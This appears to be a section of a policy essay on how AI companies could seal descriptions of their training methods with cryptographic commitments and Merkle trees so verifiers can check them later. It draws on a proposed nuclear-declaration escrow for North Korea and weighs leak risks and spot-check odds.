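A company could also write down its method now and let nobody read it, using a cryptographic commitment. This is a short code that fixes a hidden text, so that its owner can later prove the text has not changed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applies the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of any deal, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if talks failed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site as talks progressed.

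The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody should be able to find two different texts that give the same string.

Suppose a company in early 2024 had wanted to seal the sentence "We reward the model for correct answers to mathematics problems." It would have taken four steps:

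1. Write the sentence, *m*.
2. Generate a long random number, *r*, and keep it secret.
3. Join the two, compute the hash *H*(*m*, *r*) and publish it.
4. If challenged, show the verifier *m* and *r*. The verifier computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

For a short idea, the scheme is useless without the random number. Scher and Thiergart explain that nobody can reverse-engineer the original message from its hash, but this holds only if nobody can guess the message. A rival who can guess it can hash each guess and look for a match.

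Suppose the rival knows the 200 research directions from the earlier example and has an AI model write a million one-sentence versions of each. A single graphics chip can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could hash all 200 million guesses in about 0.2 seconds.

| Random number *r* | Hashes to try | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 0.2 seconds |
| Four decimal digits | 2 trillion | About 33 minutes |
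| 256 random bits | About 2 × 10^85 | About 7 × 10^68 years |

Without a random number, the rival either finds the sentence almost at once or learns that its exact wording was not on the list. Adding 256 random bits prevents both, because the rival can't recognise a correct guess. Philippe and colleagues state this condition formally, requiring that the hashed values come from a random distribution with high entropy, meaning that they are very hard to predict. The random number is even more important for a coarse form with fixed categories, because there are so few possible entries to try.

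The company should also choose a new *r* for every update. If it reused the old one, an unchanged project would produce the same hash each quarter, and outsiders could see which projects had changed.

Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, which the inspectors supply. The company needs that number to compute the hash, so it must have made the commitment after receiving it. Publication shows that the company made the commitment no later than the publication date.

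### Opening one entry at a time

With a single hash of a whole declaration, its owner could prove what one entry said only by revealing all of them. Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree instead. The owner hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash at the top fixes the entire declaration. The owner can then prove that an entry was in the declaration by revealing only that entry and the few hashes that connect it to the top.

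They lay a grid over North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points. Each point has a place in the tree, which holds a commitment either to the description of a North Korean site there or to "nothing here". They expect only 100 to 200 sites, but an outsider can't tell which points have one.

The grid also helps show whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects a secret site, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea must open only the matching entry in the tree. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can plan a visit. If the entry is empty, North Korea must accept a special inspection at those coordinates to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. It can't secretly add the site after the challenge, because that would change the hash at the top of the tree.

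AI methods have no coordinates, so a verifier who suspects that a company is using a banned method can't point to the place in the tree where the method's description should be. The nearest substitute is probably the project number in the company's computing logs. The verifier could pick a large job from a data centre's records, read its project number and ask the company to open that entry. This would catch a job with no sealed description, provided that the verifier knew about the data centre. The rule would also have to allow only one sealed description per project, or a company could seal several and open whichever suited it best.

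Philippe and colleagues also seal information in layers. In their example of a weapons store, the first layer gives the store's type, location and status. The second, which North Korea could open later, gives the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends this approach with a "passport" for tracking individual warheads. An AI company could put a project's purpose and scale in the first layer and its method in the second.

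### What a sealed description can't prove

A commitment proves that the text is the one the company sealed, but the text may still be false, incomplete or too vague to mean anything. A company could seal "various improvements to training" and open it years later, having said something true but uninformative. Somebody has to compare a description with the code to find out whether it is true, so the company must also keep the code.

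Opening the entry discloses the secret to whoever reads it, and the memory problem returns. It can also make a leak worse, because a rival who hears only a rumour about a method can't be sure it is true. If a reviewer leaks the sentence together with *r*, the rival can compute the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the sentence is genuine. The company should therefore have the reviewer check the match on a computer in the company's office, and never let *r* leave the building.

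A company might also refuse to open an entry or say that it has lost the random number. Nobody could then recover the text, so the agreement would have to treat any failure to open an entry as a breach.

Hash functions can fail too. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, which was once a standard. A company able to do this could prepare a true description and a harmless one with the same hash, then reveal only the harmless one. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays binding if at least one of them remains secure. Experts had expected SHA-1's failure for years, so there would probably be time to replace old commitments.

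North Korea might be as unwilling to reveal a missile site in ten years as it is now, but the commercial value of an AI method fades. An agreement could therefore require companies to open every sealed entry after, say, two years. A company that sealed a false description in 2027 would have to worry about an inspector reading it in 2029. This might deter an established company, but it wouldn't help a verifier who has to decide in 2027 whether the research is allowed to continue.

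### Choosing who reads it, and when

| | Confidential filing | Inside reviewer | Cryptographic commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the detail | Officials who receive the file | A few approved people | Nobody outside the company until it opens the entry |
| When | At a deadline or on request | During the review | After a challenge or on a fixed date |
| What everyone else learns | At most a summary | The reviewer's conclusion and the effect of redactions | That a sealed text exists |
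| What the verifier can check | Whether the file fits its other evidence | Whether code, logs and employees' accounts support the declaration | Whether the text has changed |
| Where a leak would come from | Government files and staff | A reviewer's memory | Whoever reads the opened entry |

Filing the details with a regulator creates the most copies. An official can consult the file at any time, but so can a spy who gets into the regulator's computers. A commitment creates no readable copy outside the company, but the verifier learns almost nothing from it alone. A reviewer can find out the most about whether a declaration is true, but then also knows the secret.

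A company could also combine these approaches by filing a coarse entry for each project and sealing a written description of the method. If something in the logs needed explaining, one reviewer would open the sealed text at the company's office, compare it with the code and report only whether they matched. For most projects, no outsider would ever read the sealed text.

The fewer entries the reviewer opens, though, the safer it is to lie. In an invented case, a company has 500 sealed projects and a reviewer opens ten at random each year, leaving 490 sealed. If the company has falsified 50 of the descriptions, the reviewer has about a 65 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 2 per cent. Opening 100 entries would raise that to 20 per cent, but the reviewer would then know 100 of the company's methods. Random checks can catch widespread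 lying, but a single false entry is likely to stay sealed unless a log or an employee gives the reviewer a reason to open it.
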